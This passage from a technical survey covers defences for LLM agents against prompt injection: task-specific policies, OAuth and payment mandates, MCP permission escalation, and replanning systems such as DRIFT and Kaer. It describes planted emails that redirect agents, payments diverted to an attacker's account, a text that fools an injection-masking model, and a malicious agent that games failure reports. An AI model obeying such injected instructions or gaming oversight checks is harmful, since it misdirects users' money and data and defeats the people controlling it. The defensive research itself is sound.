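Conseca caused about as many task failures as the permissive fixed policy. Some of these happened because Conseca blocked actions that a task did not strictly need, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary into it, and the simple agent then failed to find another way.

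They also planted an email with an instruction to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. Without a policy, the agent obeyed even when the user had only asked it to categorise emails. With Conseca, it could forward messages only when the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails, in which case forwarding might be what the user wanted. This illustrates well what a policy for each purpose can do, but one planted message is a small test. Conseca also checks each action separately, so it would not detect an agent flooding someone's inbox with individually harmless emails.

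*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small language for such policies. A rule allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions, such as a maximum, a list of permitted values or a text pattern. The checker applies the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that matches neither. After a blocked call, the agent receives an error message with the reason and a reminder of the user's task, so it can try something else.

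Progent's conditions refer only to the current call. A rule can cap a payment at 300 euros, but limiting the agent to one payment would require changing the policy after the first.

A model writes the initial policy from the user's request and the list of tools. With GPT-4o, this policy alone reduced the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%, with little effect on the number of tasks completed. Letting a model revise the policy during the run reduced it to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there used a tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a legitimate one. Rules that Shi and colleagues wrote by hand, knowing which tools to trust, stopped all of them.

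These results are strong, but an attack that stays within what the task needs would still succeed, and Shi and colleagues place such attacks outside Progent's scope. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that, however reliable the check is, the guarantee depends on the policy being correct and complete. Policies are also easy to write for AgentDojo, because most of its requests state clearly what the user wants. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested Progent on longer tasks with an average of 33 tools, compared with about 20 in AgentDojo, and it completed far fewer of them. They attribute this to the difficulty of writing accurate policies for so many tools. But every task in their benchmark also requires the agent to adapt to what it finds, which probably accounts for some of the loss.

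### A grammar for a team of agents

When several agents share a task, a policy can restrict which agent may act after which. ControlValve, a defence that Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) describe in *Kaer*, creates such a policy for each task. It treats the permitted sequences of agents as a grammar, much as a grammar for a language defines the permitted sequences of words. For the electrician's bill, a grammar might be:

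```
task    -> reading payment_agent mail_agent
reading -> mail_agent | mail_agent reading
```

The mail agent can run as many times as it needs to find the bill. The payment agent then runs once, and the mail agent runs once more to write to the electrician. This fixes the order of the agents but leaves the number of steps open, so it is looser than a plan and tighter than a list of agents.

A model adds rules about what input each agent may receive, where that input may come from and whether the call is appropriate in context. A program can check the grammar, but judging whether a call is appropriate requires another model, which may have to read text that an attacker wrote.

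If a call fails the check, ControlValve looks for another agent that the grammar permits. It cannot use agents outside the grammar, which limits it on tasks that change along the way. On a benchmark of such tasks, it blocked 69.8% of attacks with one model and 80.4% with another.

### The crash log and the new colleague

Xiang and colleagues give two examples in which even a task-specific policy omits something the agent needs. In one, a developer asks an agent to "investigate why the service is crashing and implement a fix." A reasonable policy lets the agent read the source code and run the tests. But the service crashes only in production, and the evidence is in `/var/log/myservice/error.log`, which the policy leaves out because nobody knew it would matter. After reading the log, the agent may need to open and change other unlisted files.

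The other example comes from AgentDojo. A user asks the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to the necessary channels, saying the details are in a message from Bob to Alice. The user knows which tools the task requires, but the policy's author cannot fill in the colleague's name or the channels until somebody reads the message.

A broader policy would let both tasks finish. The developer could allow the agent to read everything under `/var/log`, and the user could allow it to invite anyone to any channel. But other services' logs may contain passwords or customers' details, and an agent allowed to invite anyone could invite an attacker. Mallick and colleagues make the same objection to extending ControlValve's grammar to cover every agent that a task might need, because the grammar would then permit so much that there would be little reason to have one.

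### Declaring by description

A policy can refer to something without naming it. For the Slack task, the user could allow the agent to read Alice's inbox, invite the person named in Bob's message, and add her to the channels listed there. The rule is complete before anyone opens the inbox, and the system fills in the names later. It is much stricter than permission to invite anyone. The agent could not follow an instruction on a web page to invite a second guest, because that name would not have come from Bob's message.

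*Trident* (2026) describes a system that uses rules of this kind, called policy templates, which an administrator writes by hand. Before the agent reads any untrusted data, a model selects the templates that suit the request and may make them stricter but not looser. One template permits a single payment of up to $5,000, provided that the receiving account comes from the company's record of an existing vendor.

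A program can check this template before θ has a value. Let A(R(θ)) be the set of calls that the rule R allows for a particular θ, and let Θ be the set of values that θ may take. The template as a whole then covers

range(R) = ⋃ A(R(θ)), taken over all θ in Θ

With three vendors on file, the range covers payments of up to $5,000 to three accounts. The checker can confirm in advance that all of these payments are within the task's limits and the company's general policy.

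In the example, a manager forwards a caterer's invoice and the user asks the agent to deal with it. The email determines which vendor the agent looks up, but the account number comes from the vendor's record, so a false number in the email fails the check. No trusted record contains the amount, so the template can only cap it. Whoever wrote the email could still inflate the bill up to the cap or direct the payment to another vendor on file.

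The same method would stop a payment to the false account number on the electrician's bill and still allow the real one, but only if somebody had already recorded her account. If this were her first job for the user, there would be no record from which to fill in the blank.

Bob's message offers less protection because it is the only source for the new colleague's name. The description lets whoever writes the message choose the guest. Normally that is Bob, but it could be someone who has broken into his account or whose text he pasted in without reading it closely. A model also has to find the name in ordinary prose, and may pick the wrong one if Bob mentions two people.

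Some descriptions refer to places where strangers can write. A developer might allow the agent to open any file named in the error log. But services often log the requests that caused an error, so a stranger could get a file name into the log by sending a malformed request.

The checker also has to confirm that a value came from the source named in the description. Kekatos and colleagues tested rules that depend on where a payee came from. A single planted line defeated a simple version of the check in 94–99% of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. They stopped this attack by tying the rule to the particular lookup that produced the value. The revised rule caught as many attacks as before and flagged no more harmless runs.

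Trident's checker likewise logs which tool, record and field supplied each value. It also treats anything an agent wrote during an earlier task as untrusted. Otherwise, an injection could make the agent change a vendor's account number one day and pay the new account the next.

*Trident* compares its system with Progent on 45 tasks, nearly all of which depend partly on what the agent reads. Under attack, Trident completed 54.2% to 74.2% of tasks across four models, and Progent 33.9% to 68.7%. When the researchers granted every request for approval, 3.4% to 4.8% of attacks succeeded against Trident and 7.0% to 41.8% against Progent.

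The templates probably explain little of this difference. When the researchers replaced their handwritten company policies, which contain the templates, with generic ones, completion under attack with GPT-4.1 fell only from 54.2% to 52.5%, and requests for approval rose from 0.91 to 1.07 per run. The bigger factor is probably that Trident hides untrusted text from both the model that plans and the model that writes the policy, whereas Progent shows it to both.

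A description can also be so broad that it limits almost nothing. If the user asks the agent to "do what this email says", anything in the email is part of the request, including text added by an attacker. *Trident* concludes that no policy can always distinguish the attacker's additions from the rest of the email. On its three tasks of this kind, between 13.9% and 27.8% of attacks succeeded when the researchers granted every request for approval.

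## Authorization grants that name the operation

CaMeL, Progent and Trident enforce their policies in software that runs alongside the agent. If an operator misconfigures that software or an attacker bypasses it, the agent's request reaches the bank unchecked. The bank can run its own checks, but it hasn't seen the user's request or the agent's plan. So the payment request has to come with the user's permission, in a form that the bank's code can test.

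### Tokens and scopes

Many online services handle permissions with OAuth, a family of standards that lets one program use a person's account on another service without the password. People rely on it when they let an application read their calendar or connect a tool to their cloud account (Flanagan, 2026, *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*).

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents can use the same standards. The agent sends the user to an authorization server, which handles permissions for the bank. The user logs in there and approves the request, and the agent receives an access token to send with its calls. The token identifies the agent, the user and the service it is for, and specifies what the agent may do. Kasselman and colleagues insist that the language model must never have access to the agent's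 credentials, so that a prompt injection can't make the model reveal them.

The permission in a token is usually a scope, a short label such as `payments:write`. A scope has the same weakness as a list of tools, since this one would let the agent pay the stranger as well as the electrician.

Tokens can also be stolen. Flanagan compares the common kind of token to cash, because whoever holds it can often use it. An existing extension ties the token to a cryptographic key, so a thief needs both. The OAuth working group discussed another way to do this in September 2026. Neither method helps against prompt injection, because an agent that obeys the stranger's message still has its own token and key.

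### Writing the payment into the grant

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, approved a more precise kind of permission in 2023. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, also known as RFC 9396, accept that scopes are good enough for a request to read someone's profile. They are not good enough for "please let me transfer an amount of 45 Euros to Merchant A". The standard adds a parameter called `authorization_details`, which describes the operation in structured fields. If the electrician has billed 240 euros, the grant might be:

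```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "240.00"},
  "creditorName": "The electrician",
  "creditorAccount": {"iban": "DE89370400440532013000"}
}]
```

When the payment request arrives, the bank compares it with these fields:

| Question | Can the bank answer it? |
| --- | --- |
| Did the authorization server issue this token, for this bank, and is it still valid? | Yes |
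| Do the amount and the account match the grant? | Yes |
| Has the agent already used the grant? | Yes, if the bank keeps a record |
| Does the account belong to the electrician? | Only if the bank can compare her name with the account holder's |
| Does the user owe her the money? | No |

The bank makes these comparisons even if the agent is following the stranger's instructions. But it can't tell whether a payment that matches the grant serves the user.

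The grant also comes after the agent has read the email, so it isn't a declaration. If the agent has mistaken the stranger's message for the bill, it will request a grant for the stranger's account, and once the user approves, every comparison in the table will succeed. Approval does fix the payment, whatever the agent reads next. The user also approves the actual figures, but few people know their electrician's account number well enough to notice a false one.

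A bank could instead define a type of grant that sets a maximum amount and lists accepted payees, and the user could approve the grant before the agent opens the inbox. This would match the policy with limits for the electrician's bill, including its gaps, except that the bank would enforce it.

Kasselman and colleagues extend the idea to the bank's internal services. One payment may pass through several of them, and if each passes the original token to the next, someone may find it in a log file and use it for a larger payment. They recommend exchanging the original token, when the request enters the bank's systems, for a transaction token that is tied to a single transaction and becomes useless if anyone changes the amount.

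### What the user signs for a purchase

A purchase from a shop involves more parties than a bank transfer, and each of them wants evidence that the user agreed. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, provides that evidence in signed statements called mandates. In the current version, described in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a checkout mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy the goods. A payment mandate shows the company holding the user's payment details that the agent may pay for them.

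The user approves mandates on a screen that no language model may operate, which the specification calls a trusted surface. All verification must run in deterministic code, even at a shop that uses a model to talk to customers.

If the user is present, the shop first signs a description of the basket and its price. The agent prepares both mandates, and the trusted surface shows them to the user, who signs them. The mandates contain a hash of the shop's signed description, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the description changes. If the agent later swapped the goods or changed the price, the hash would no longer match. According to the specification, an ordinary checkout page could often do the same job, since the user is there to look at the basket.

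Mandates are more useful when the user is absent. The user can't sign for a basket that doesn't exist yet, so they sign "open" mandates that limit what the agent may buy and pay. These contain the agent's public key so that nobody else can use them. The specification recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs the final mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones. The shop checks the basket against the user's constraints, and the company holding the payment details checks the payment.

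Worldline's *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, a payment company's guide that still uses the protocol's older terms, gives the example of a customer who wants limited-edition sneakers from a particular shop. They go on sale next Tuesday, and the customer will pay up to 250 euros. In the current terms, the difference between the two cases would be:

| Detail | User present | User absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
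| Goods | The basket on the screen | Whatever fits the description |
| Price | The exact price | Any price under 250 euros |
| Time | Now | Any time before the mandate expires |
| Signature on the final purchase | User's | Agent's |

The cap and the expiry date replace figures the user can't know yet. They limit the loss, but the mandate still allows a compromised agent to accept an offer of 249 euros for the sneakers when they cost 180.

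An agent could also use an open mandate for more than one purchase. Under the specification, an agent must not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. But this rule applies to the shopping agent, which the specification elsewhere treats as a potential attacker. A shop that sees one valid purchase cannot know about a second purchase at another shop. The company holding the payment details is more likely to notice, because both payments may pass through it. "At most one payment" is harder to enforce here than inside an agent because the history is split among several companies.

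The electrician could use the protocol if she issued signed checkouts instead of emailing her bills. A mandate naming her as the seller would then exclude a checkout signed by the stranger. Somebody would first have to record who she was, as with Trident's vendor records.

### Asking for more permission during a task

A grant can be too narrow for the same reasons a plan can. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that an agent's task may run for a long time and need more privileges as new information arrives. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way to connect agents to tools and data, lets a server refuse a call and name the permission that would have been enough.

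Suppose the user has let the agent read files, and it now tries to save the electrician's receipt. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the current version from July, the file server can answer:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="files:write"
```

The program running the agent then asks the authorization server for a new token, usually with the user's approval, and repeats the call. It requests

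new scopes = scopes requested before ∪ scopes named in the refusal

so that it doesn't lose the right to read files when it gains the right to write them. The server may work out the necessary scopes from the arguments of the particular call, and it should name all of them at once to spare the user a series of requests.

Very little of this is compulsory:

| Behaviour | Status in the July 2026 version |
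| --- | --- |
| A server supports authorization at all | Optional |
| A server with authorization rejects tokens issued for other servers | Required |
| A server names the missing scopes when it refuses a call | Recommended |
| A client acting for a user requests the wider permission | Recommended |
| A client limits its retries | Recommended |
| A person approves the wider permission | Left to the authorization server |

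The rules apply only to servers that the agent reaches over HTTP. A tool that runs as a local program is supposed to take its credentials from its environment.

Support has been uneven. In February 2026, a user of the Cursor code editor reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026) that the editor offered no way to widen a permission during a session, so the user had to log out completely and consent again.

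Each new permission request includes all the earlier ones, so permissions tend to accumulate. An agent that needed to write one file can keep writing files until the token expires or somebody revokes it. This is convenient, but it gives the agent more access than the principle of least privilege allows. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, describes an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database. The call goes ahead because the user granted the necessary scope three hours earlier, when connecting the server. The protocol has no standard way for the server to require a person to confirm this particular deletion, because the procedure for widening permission starts only when a scope is missing.

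An attacker may also trigger the request for wider permission. If an injection causes the agent to try a forbidden call, the server's refusal can lead to a consent page in the middle of a task the user requested, even though the server and the program running the agent have both behaved correctly.

A more detailed refusal would help the user see what they were approving. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes such a refusal for the structured grants of RFC 9396. The bank could reply that the grant is insufficient and attach a corrected one that the agent could use directly in its next request. If the user had approved 300 euros and the genuine bill came to 340, the consent page could show the new amount instead of asking for a general right to make payments.

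A draft by Parecki would let an agent widen its authority more quickly. The agent would work with a narrow access token and keep a broader refresh token, a credential used to obtain new access tokens. When it needed more authority, it could use the refresh token to get it without a new authorization procedure. The narrow token would limit the damage if a thief stole it. The user would not be interrupted, but they would have to approve the broader authority at the start instead of deciding when the agent needed it.

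Many agents already ask the user to confirm an action in the agent's own window. Kasselman and colleagues say that an agent must not treat this confirmation as sufficient authorization and should turn it into an approval from the authorization server, for example through a notification on the user's phone. They concede that the existing protocol for this fits poorly when the need for confirmation arises mid-task and may need further design work.

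### Drafts that tie a token to a task

A structured grant describes an operation without recording which task it belongs to. If the user cancels the task, the tokens the agent collected for it may remain valid. Several proposals from 2026 would link grants to tasks. Most are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months unless updated or replaced. The IETF has approved none of these drafts as standards.

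*Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how to connect a task description to an agent's permissions. The agent submits a description of its task that includes a goal, such as reconciling a quarter's invoices and posting adjustments under $500, along with the services it needs, any limits and an expiry date. The authorization server translates the description into a set of structured permissions, which a person approves. The server then records the approved task, which McGuinness calls a mission. Each token issued for the mission may carry all of these permissions or a subset, together with a hash of the full set that auditors can trace back to the approval.

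The description itself grants no authority. An agent can't use a broadly worded goal to justify a payment, because the bank enforces only the permissions in the token. The agent's plan grants no authority either, so the agent can change its steps freely, but it needs a new approval to enlarge A.

McGuinness lets a server use a language model to derive permissions from free text, but recommends that the agent propose specific permissions and the server only narrow them. The same proposal under the same version of the server's policy must then produce the same result, so someone can check it later.

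For tasks whose details are not yet known, McGuinness recommends limits that hold for every object the agent might encounter. A mission to reconcile a customer's accounts would name the customer, a maximum amount and a period, but not the individual invoices. For the electrician's bill, the mission could allow payments of up to 300 euros each to her account. It could not limit the agent to one payment, because the draft defines no running totals of payments or money. The mission can cap how many times the server issues tokens, but an agent might make several payments with one token. A separate experimental draft covers cumulative limits.

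Cancelling the mission stops the server from issuing more tokens. Any token the agent already has may still work until it expires, unless the bank checks the mission's status. McGuinness also leaves out any judgment of whether an action serves the mission's purpose. For agents that take consequential actions, the draft calls for another layer to check each action.

Contributors to Kasselman and colleagues' document work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. The document concentrates on identifying agents and applying existing standards to them, and doesn't cover how to turn a task into a set of permissions. Flanagan (2026) reports in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* that an IETF working group has since taken up the work. Adoption gives the document more standing than an individual submission, but it is still a draft.

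Flanagan also distinguishes two unrelated proposals that are both called AAuth. Rosenberg and White's would extend OAuth. Hardt's is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, another standards body. An exploratory companion draft to Hardt's proposal, *AAuth-Mission* (2026), borrows from the military practice of giving a unit an objective and constraints and letting it act without asking permission at every step.

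Other individual drafts put the declaration in the token. *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) adds fields for the task, its limits and any need for human oversight, but that version expired in August. *Intent Token* (Williams, 2026) describes a signed token that names an action before the agent performs it and prevents a second agent from receiving more authority than the first could give. Williams has applied for a patent on the underlying framework, which may discourage adoption.

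### What phone permissions suggest about when to ask

All these designs require someone's approval, and phones offer a precedent for when to ask for it. Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions when the user installed it, and the user could accept them all or cancel the installation.

In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied whether people used this opportunity. They surveyed 308 Android users online and observed and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory. In each study, only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during installation. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. A minority noticed the warnings and understood them reasonably well, but the list did not help most people make a good decision.

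Since Android 6.0, released in 2015, apps can request sensitive permissions, such as access to the camera or location, while they are running. For example, an app can request location access when the user opens its map. Android then saves the user's answer.

Asking at first use also has a weakness, because the app may later request the same data for a different purpose. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, followed 131 people and found that their decisions depended on the circumstances of each request. A classifier that used those circumstances predicted people's decisions correctly 96.8% of the time, making about a quarter as many errors as the systems then in use.

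These findings support asking close to the action, and asking again when circumstances have changed. They don't show that better timing helps people understand what they approve, since Felt and colleagues found poor comprehension as well as poor attention and did not test requests at first use. A scope that the user grants when connecting a server, three hours before the agent deletes a database, is much like the old installation screen. A request to pay 240 euros to a named account, shown when the agent is ready to pay, at least lets the user decide just before the payment is made.

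## Changing the plan when a new step becomes necessary

A user can approve a payment of 240 euros to a named account only if the bill contains an account number. Suppose the electrician's email has no account number, but says that customers now pay through a new portal and gives a link. This may be true, or it may be fraud by someone who has broken into her mailbox. The declaration allowed the agent to read mail, pay an account and send a confirmation, but not to open a website. The agent can finish only by replanning, which means changing the plan after execution has begun.

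### How a new step arises

Xiang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to fetch last week's sales from a billing service and plot the trend. The agent plans to call the address `/v1/invoices`, but the service returns error 410 ("Gone") because `/v2/invoices/search` has replaced it. The agent then has to read the new documentation, switch addresses and change the code that interprets the reply. An agent with a fixed plan may repeat the failing call and never finish.

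In another of their examples, a developer asks an agent to run a program's unit tests, which check its parts separately, and fix whatever fails. It is easy to plan in advance to run the tests, read the log and change the code, but the right change depends on the failure. One failure may come from a boundary that is off by one, and another from two processes that interfere with each other and need reorganising. Each change can also alter what fails next. Nobody could plan a branch for every possible bug, as a careful planner could have done for the withdrawn address.

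The portal is a different case again, because the data contains an instruction the agent must follow to complete the task. Such instructions are common. A shop's checkout page may display "Please log in first", and an agent that ignores it can't buy anything.

| What happens | Example | What the declaration lacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tool fails | The billing service withdraws an address | The new address |
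| A resource is missing | The evidence of a crash is in a log outside the permitted files | Permission to read the log |
| The order depends on findings | Each repaired bug exposes another | The next repair |
| The data contains a needed instruction | The electrician's email sends customers to a portal | A visit to the portal and a payment there |

The error code comes from the billing service and has one fixed meaning, but the instruction to use the portal comes from whoever wrote the email and looks just like an injection. A filter that removes every instruction from outside text would remove this one too. Li and colleagues put at least one helpful instruction into every task in their AgentDyn benchmark and tested two injection detectors, ProtectAI and PIGuard. With no attack present, GPT-4o completed 53.3% of the tasks without a defence, 10% with PIGuard and none with ProtectAI.

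### Feedback that can improve a plan or corrupt it

Xiang and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents need to replan, but that this creates a "security paradox", because information that lets an agent improve its plan also lets an attacker change it. In dual-LLM terms, they want information to flow from the quarantined model back to the planner, which Willison's controller is designed to prevent.

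Mallick and colleagues explain why two easy answers don't work. One is to write a policy that anticipates every step, which fails for the same reason as extending ControlValve's grammar to every agent. Nobody knows the portal's address in advance, so the policy would have to allow payments through any website named in an email, including the stranger's.

The system could instead write a new declaration from whatever the agent has just read. If the email mentions a portal, the new policy allows the portal. Untrusted text would then determine both the agent's next action and the rule the checker applies to it, so the system would be no safer than a ReAct agent with nothing declared.

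Baya lets only error messages from its trusted interface reach the model that repairs the program, but someone must first have built that interface. DRIFT and Progent are more general compromises, in which a model proposes or approves changes during the run.

### DRIFT and departures from the plan

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with a plan and lets the agent depart from it. Before the agent reads anything, a planner writes the shortest sequence of tool calls that should complete the request, along with a checklist for the arguments of each call. The agent then chooses its own calls, and any call that fits the sequence and the checklist goes ahead.

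If the call departs from the sequence, DRIFT's response depends on the kind of tool being called. A model has sorted the tools into those that only read, those that change data, and those that affect third parties, such as by sending an email. DRIFT allows all calls to tools that only read. For the others, a model judges whether the new sequence still serves the user's request. If it does, DRIFT adds the call to the plan. Otherwise, DRIFT asks the user, which counted as a refusal in the tests.

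A separate model reads every tool result and lists any instructions that conflict with the user's request. Ordinary code then masks those instructions before the result enters the agent's memory.

The developers added these parts one at a time, using GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo:

| Version | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 63.6% | 30.7% |
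| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan with approved departures | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| The same, with conflicting instructions masked | 57.3% | 1.4% |

Allowing departures from the plan recovered about three quarters of the tasks that the fixed plan had lost, much as permission to read more did for IPIGuard. The fixed plan did nearly as well on tasks of one or two calls, but its success rate fell sharply on tasks of three or more.

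In six AgentDojo tasks, the user's request does not state the real task, as in "do what this email says". The undefended agent completed 25.7% of these, DRIFT completed 17.8%, and CaMeL completed none.

In the portal case, DRIFT would let the agent open the link, because opening a link only reads data. It would refer a payment there to the judge. The judge sees the user's request, the original sequence and the current one, but not the email, so instructions in the email can't reach it directly. The judge also can't check whose portal it is. In the planner's prompt, a sequence is a list of tool names. If the judge sees no more than that, it can't distinguish a payment to the electrician from a payment to the stranger.

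Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that keeping raw text away from the judge makes it harder to attack, but object that an attacker may still steer the agent into a sequence of actions that misleads the judge. The masking model has a more obvious weakness, because it has to read text that an attacker may have written. When DRIFT's developers tried a message telling it there were no conflicting instructions to list, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 1.35% to 2.05%. An automated attack, optimised on a handful of cases, reached 1.97%. These increases are small, but the attacks were fairly simple.

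DRIFT did less well on AgentDyn, where every task requires replanning. With GPT-4o, it reduced the attack success rate from 37.8% to 0.8%, but with no attack present it completed only 30% of the tasks, while the undefended agent completed 53.3%. Li and colleagues say DRIFT completed fewer tasks because it still depends on the initial plan.

### Progent and changes to the policy

Progent changes its policy, because it has no plan to change. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy might need an update. The model is given the request, the tools and the call, but not the result, so the result can't affect this decision. If an update seems necessary, the model then reads the result and writes a new policy.

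In the current version, Shi and colleagues add a check on every update. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A solver, which is a program that can prove whether one set of logical conditions implies another, tests whether

A(new policy) ⊆ A(old policy)

Progent applies an update automatically if the new policy permits no calls beyond those already permitted. If the new policy would permit any additional call, the update needs approval. The set of permitted calls therefore cannot grow between approvals.

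In their example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks in Alice's to-do email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. One task is to post a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the updater proposes to allow reading mail and posting to Slack, which requires approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the updater restricts posts to that name, which takes effect immediately. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. Even if the injection causes the updater to add permission to send email, the solver detects the addition and the approver can refuse it.

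Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. Progent's reported 1.0% attack success rate came from a setting that approved those updates automatically, to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

Xiang and colleagues criticise Progent because its updater reads unrestricted tool results, so an attacker can target it. The solver partly addresses this, since a fooled updater can't add a permission unnoticed. But the updater may still write a proposal that persuades a person to approve the permission. It can also do harm by removing permissions. Suppose the policy allows one payment of up to 300 euros to any account. If the updater restricts the payment to the stranger's account, Progent applies the change automatically, because the new policy allows strictly less than the old one. The checker will then block a payment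 to the electrician and allow one to the stranger.

The portal would require an expansion, so the user would be asked. Progent performed poorly when tasks needed many such changes. On AgentDyn without attacks, it completed 6.7% of tasks with GPT-4o and 25% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Li and colleagues found that errors in the policy accumulated over long tasks until the policy blocked almost every useful tool.

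### Kaer's fixed list of failures

Kaer, which Mallick and colleagues introduced in November 2026, lets agents influence replanning without letting them write anything that the planner reads. It is designed for a team of agents, any of which may be malicious. A trusted program called the orchestrator runs the plan one subtask at a time, and a gateway blocks any tool the current subtask isn't allowed to use.

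When an agent can't finish its subtask, it chooses one or more reasons from a list that the developers fixed before deployment:

| Condition | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Endpoint transient fault | A tool or model failed temporarily |
| Endpoint access denied | A tool or model refused, and trying again will not help |
| No close-out | The agent gave no answer before the timeout |
| Directive underspecified | The instruction has more than one reading |
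| Directive incorrect | Something named in the instruction is wrong or does not exist |
| Capability not granted | The subtask needs a tool that the agent may not use |
| Input artifact absent | An expected file or earlier result is missing |
| Input lacks required datum | The input does not contain a value the subtask needs |
| Upstream input contradicted | Evidence contradicts the result of an earlier subtask |
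| Information not found | The agent searched its sources without success |
| Constraints unsatisfiable | No result can meet the instruction's requirements |
| Result uncorroborated | The agent has an answer but has not completed a required check |
| Budget exhausted | The agent ran out of time or calls |

The agent can report all of these except "no close-out", which the gateway records. The gateway also adds a condition when it blocks a call or a tool fails. The withdrawn billing address would probably count as "directive incorrect", because the plan named an address that no longer exists.

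The planner receives the chosen conditions, the user's request, the current plan and a record of earlier repairs, but no output from any agent. A failed agent may write a progress report, but the orchestrator gives the report only to that agent, and only if it retries the subtask.

The planner can change the plan only with seven operators:

| Operator | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Re-execute | Runs a subtask again |
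| Revise-directive | Gives a subtask a new instruction |
| Rescope | Changes which capabilities a subtask may use |
| Reassign | Gives a subtask to another agent |
| Insert | Adds a subtask |
| Prune | Removes a subtask |
| Rewire | Adds or removes the link that passes one subtask's output to another |

Each condition comes with suggested repairs. For "input artifact absent", the planner should first try rewiring so that the agent receives the missing result, then try inserting a subtask that produces it. The planner may choose other repairs, but it can't alter subtasks that have already finished.

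Enough operators in sequence could still build almost any plan, so the orchestrator also checks the result. Let Aⱼ be the agent for subtask j and Cⱼ the capabilities the subtask may use. A plan is valid if every subtask meets four conditions:

1. Aⱼ offers every capability in Cⱼ.
2. Cⱼ ⊆ C_T ∪ Xⱼ, where C_T contains the capabilities the user allowed for the task, and Xⱼ contains any the user has since allowed for this subtask and agent.
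3. If subtask j uses the output of subtask i, the policy of agent Aᵢ lets its output go to Aⱼ.
4. A later subtask uses the output of subtask j, unless j is the last.

Xⱼ starts empty. If a repair needs a capability outside C_T, the orchestrator asks the user to grant it. If the user refuses, the repair is rejected, and the planner can't propose it again for the same failure. A grant does not carry over if the planner gives the subtask to another agent.

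The orchestrator requests a repair after each failure, up to a fixed number called the repair budget. The next failure after that ends the task, so a malicious agent can't keep the system replanning forever. A separate limit ends the task after too many invalid repairs in a row.

Suppose the plan for the electrician's bill has a mail agent find the message and a payment agent pay the bill. The payment agent finds a link instead of an account number and reports "capability not granted", because it has no browser. The planner proposes to reassign the payment to a web agent. Browsing is outside C_T, so the orchestrator asks the user to approve it. If the user agrees, and the mail agent's policy lets its output go to the web agent, the repaired plan is valid and the web agent can open the link that the mail agent found.

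The email has influenced the plan even though the planner never read it. But none of the four conditions tests whether the portal belongs to the electrician, and the user approved browsing in general, not a particular website.

### How much a failure report can convey

An agent can report any subset of 12 conditions. Counting the empty subset as success, it has

2¹² = 4,096

possible reports, and therefore conveys at most log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits at each failure. This ignores anything it conveys by answering early or late, or by not answering at all. If the repair budget were five failures, the limit for the whole task would be 60 bits.

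A free-text report can carry far more information. A 100-character message using only lowercase letters and spaces can carry about 475 bits. But the difference in meaning matters more than the difference in size. The developers have fixed what each condition means, so no combination of conditions amounts to an instruction to run a particular script or visit a particular website.

A malicious agent can still choose the report that leads to the repair it wants. Mallick and colleagues describe an agent that tries to collect other agents' results by repeatedly reporting "input artifact absent". The planner responds by linking the agent's subtask to more of the earlier outputs. The user isn't asked, because no new capability is involved. The agent policies limit which outputs the agent can receive, and each report uses up some of the repair budget. Mallick and colleagues say Kaer constrains this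 attack but does not prevent it.

### The Cintra test

Existing benchmarks contained few tasks that required replanning, so Mallick and colleagues built Cintra, a set of 14 tasks, each with an obstacle that the request doesn't mention. In one, a shop limits how many prices a single client may fetch. In another, fixing each build error exposes the next. In a third, the agents must carry out an experiment described in a file, but the data for it is on the web.

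Cintra also has 14 attack goals, such as running a script that sends files to an outside address, locking a database or ending the task early. The agent that reads files is malicious in every attack, because every task uses it. Not every goal suits every task, so there are 164 combinations of task and goal. For every system and model, Mallick and colleagues ran each task and each combination five times, which gave 70 trials without an attack and 820 with one.

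They compared Kaer with a version in which failed agents report to the planner in free text, with ControlValve, and with Magentic-One, an undefended system whose orchestrator reads every agent's reply. Utility is the share of the 70 harmless trials that succeeded, and security is the share of the 820 attacks that failed:

| System | GPT-5.6 Sol: utility | Security | GPT-5.6 Terra: utility | Security | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: utility | Security |
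| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaer | 64.3% | 92.3% | 65.7% | 88.0% | 41.4% | 79.9% |
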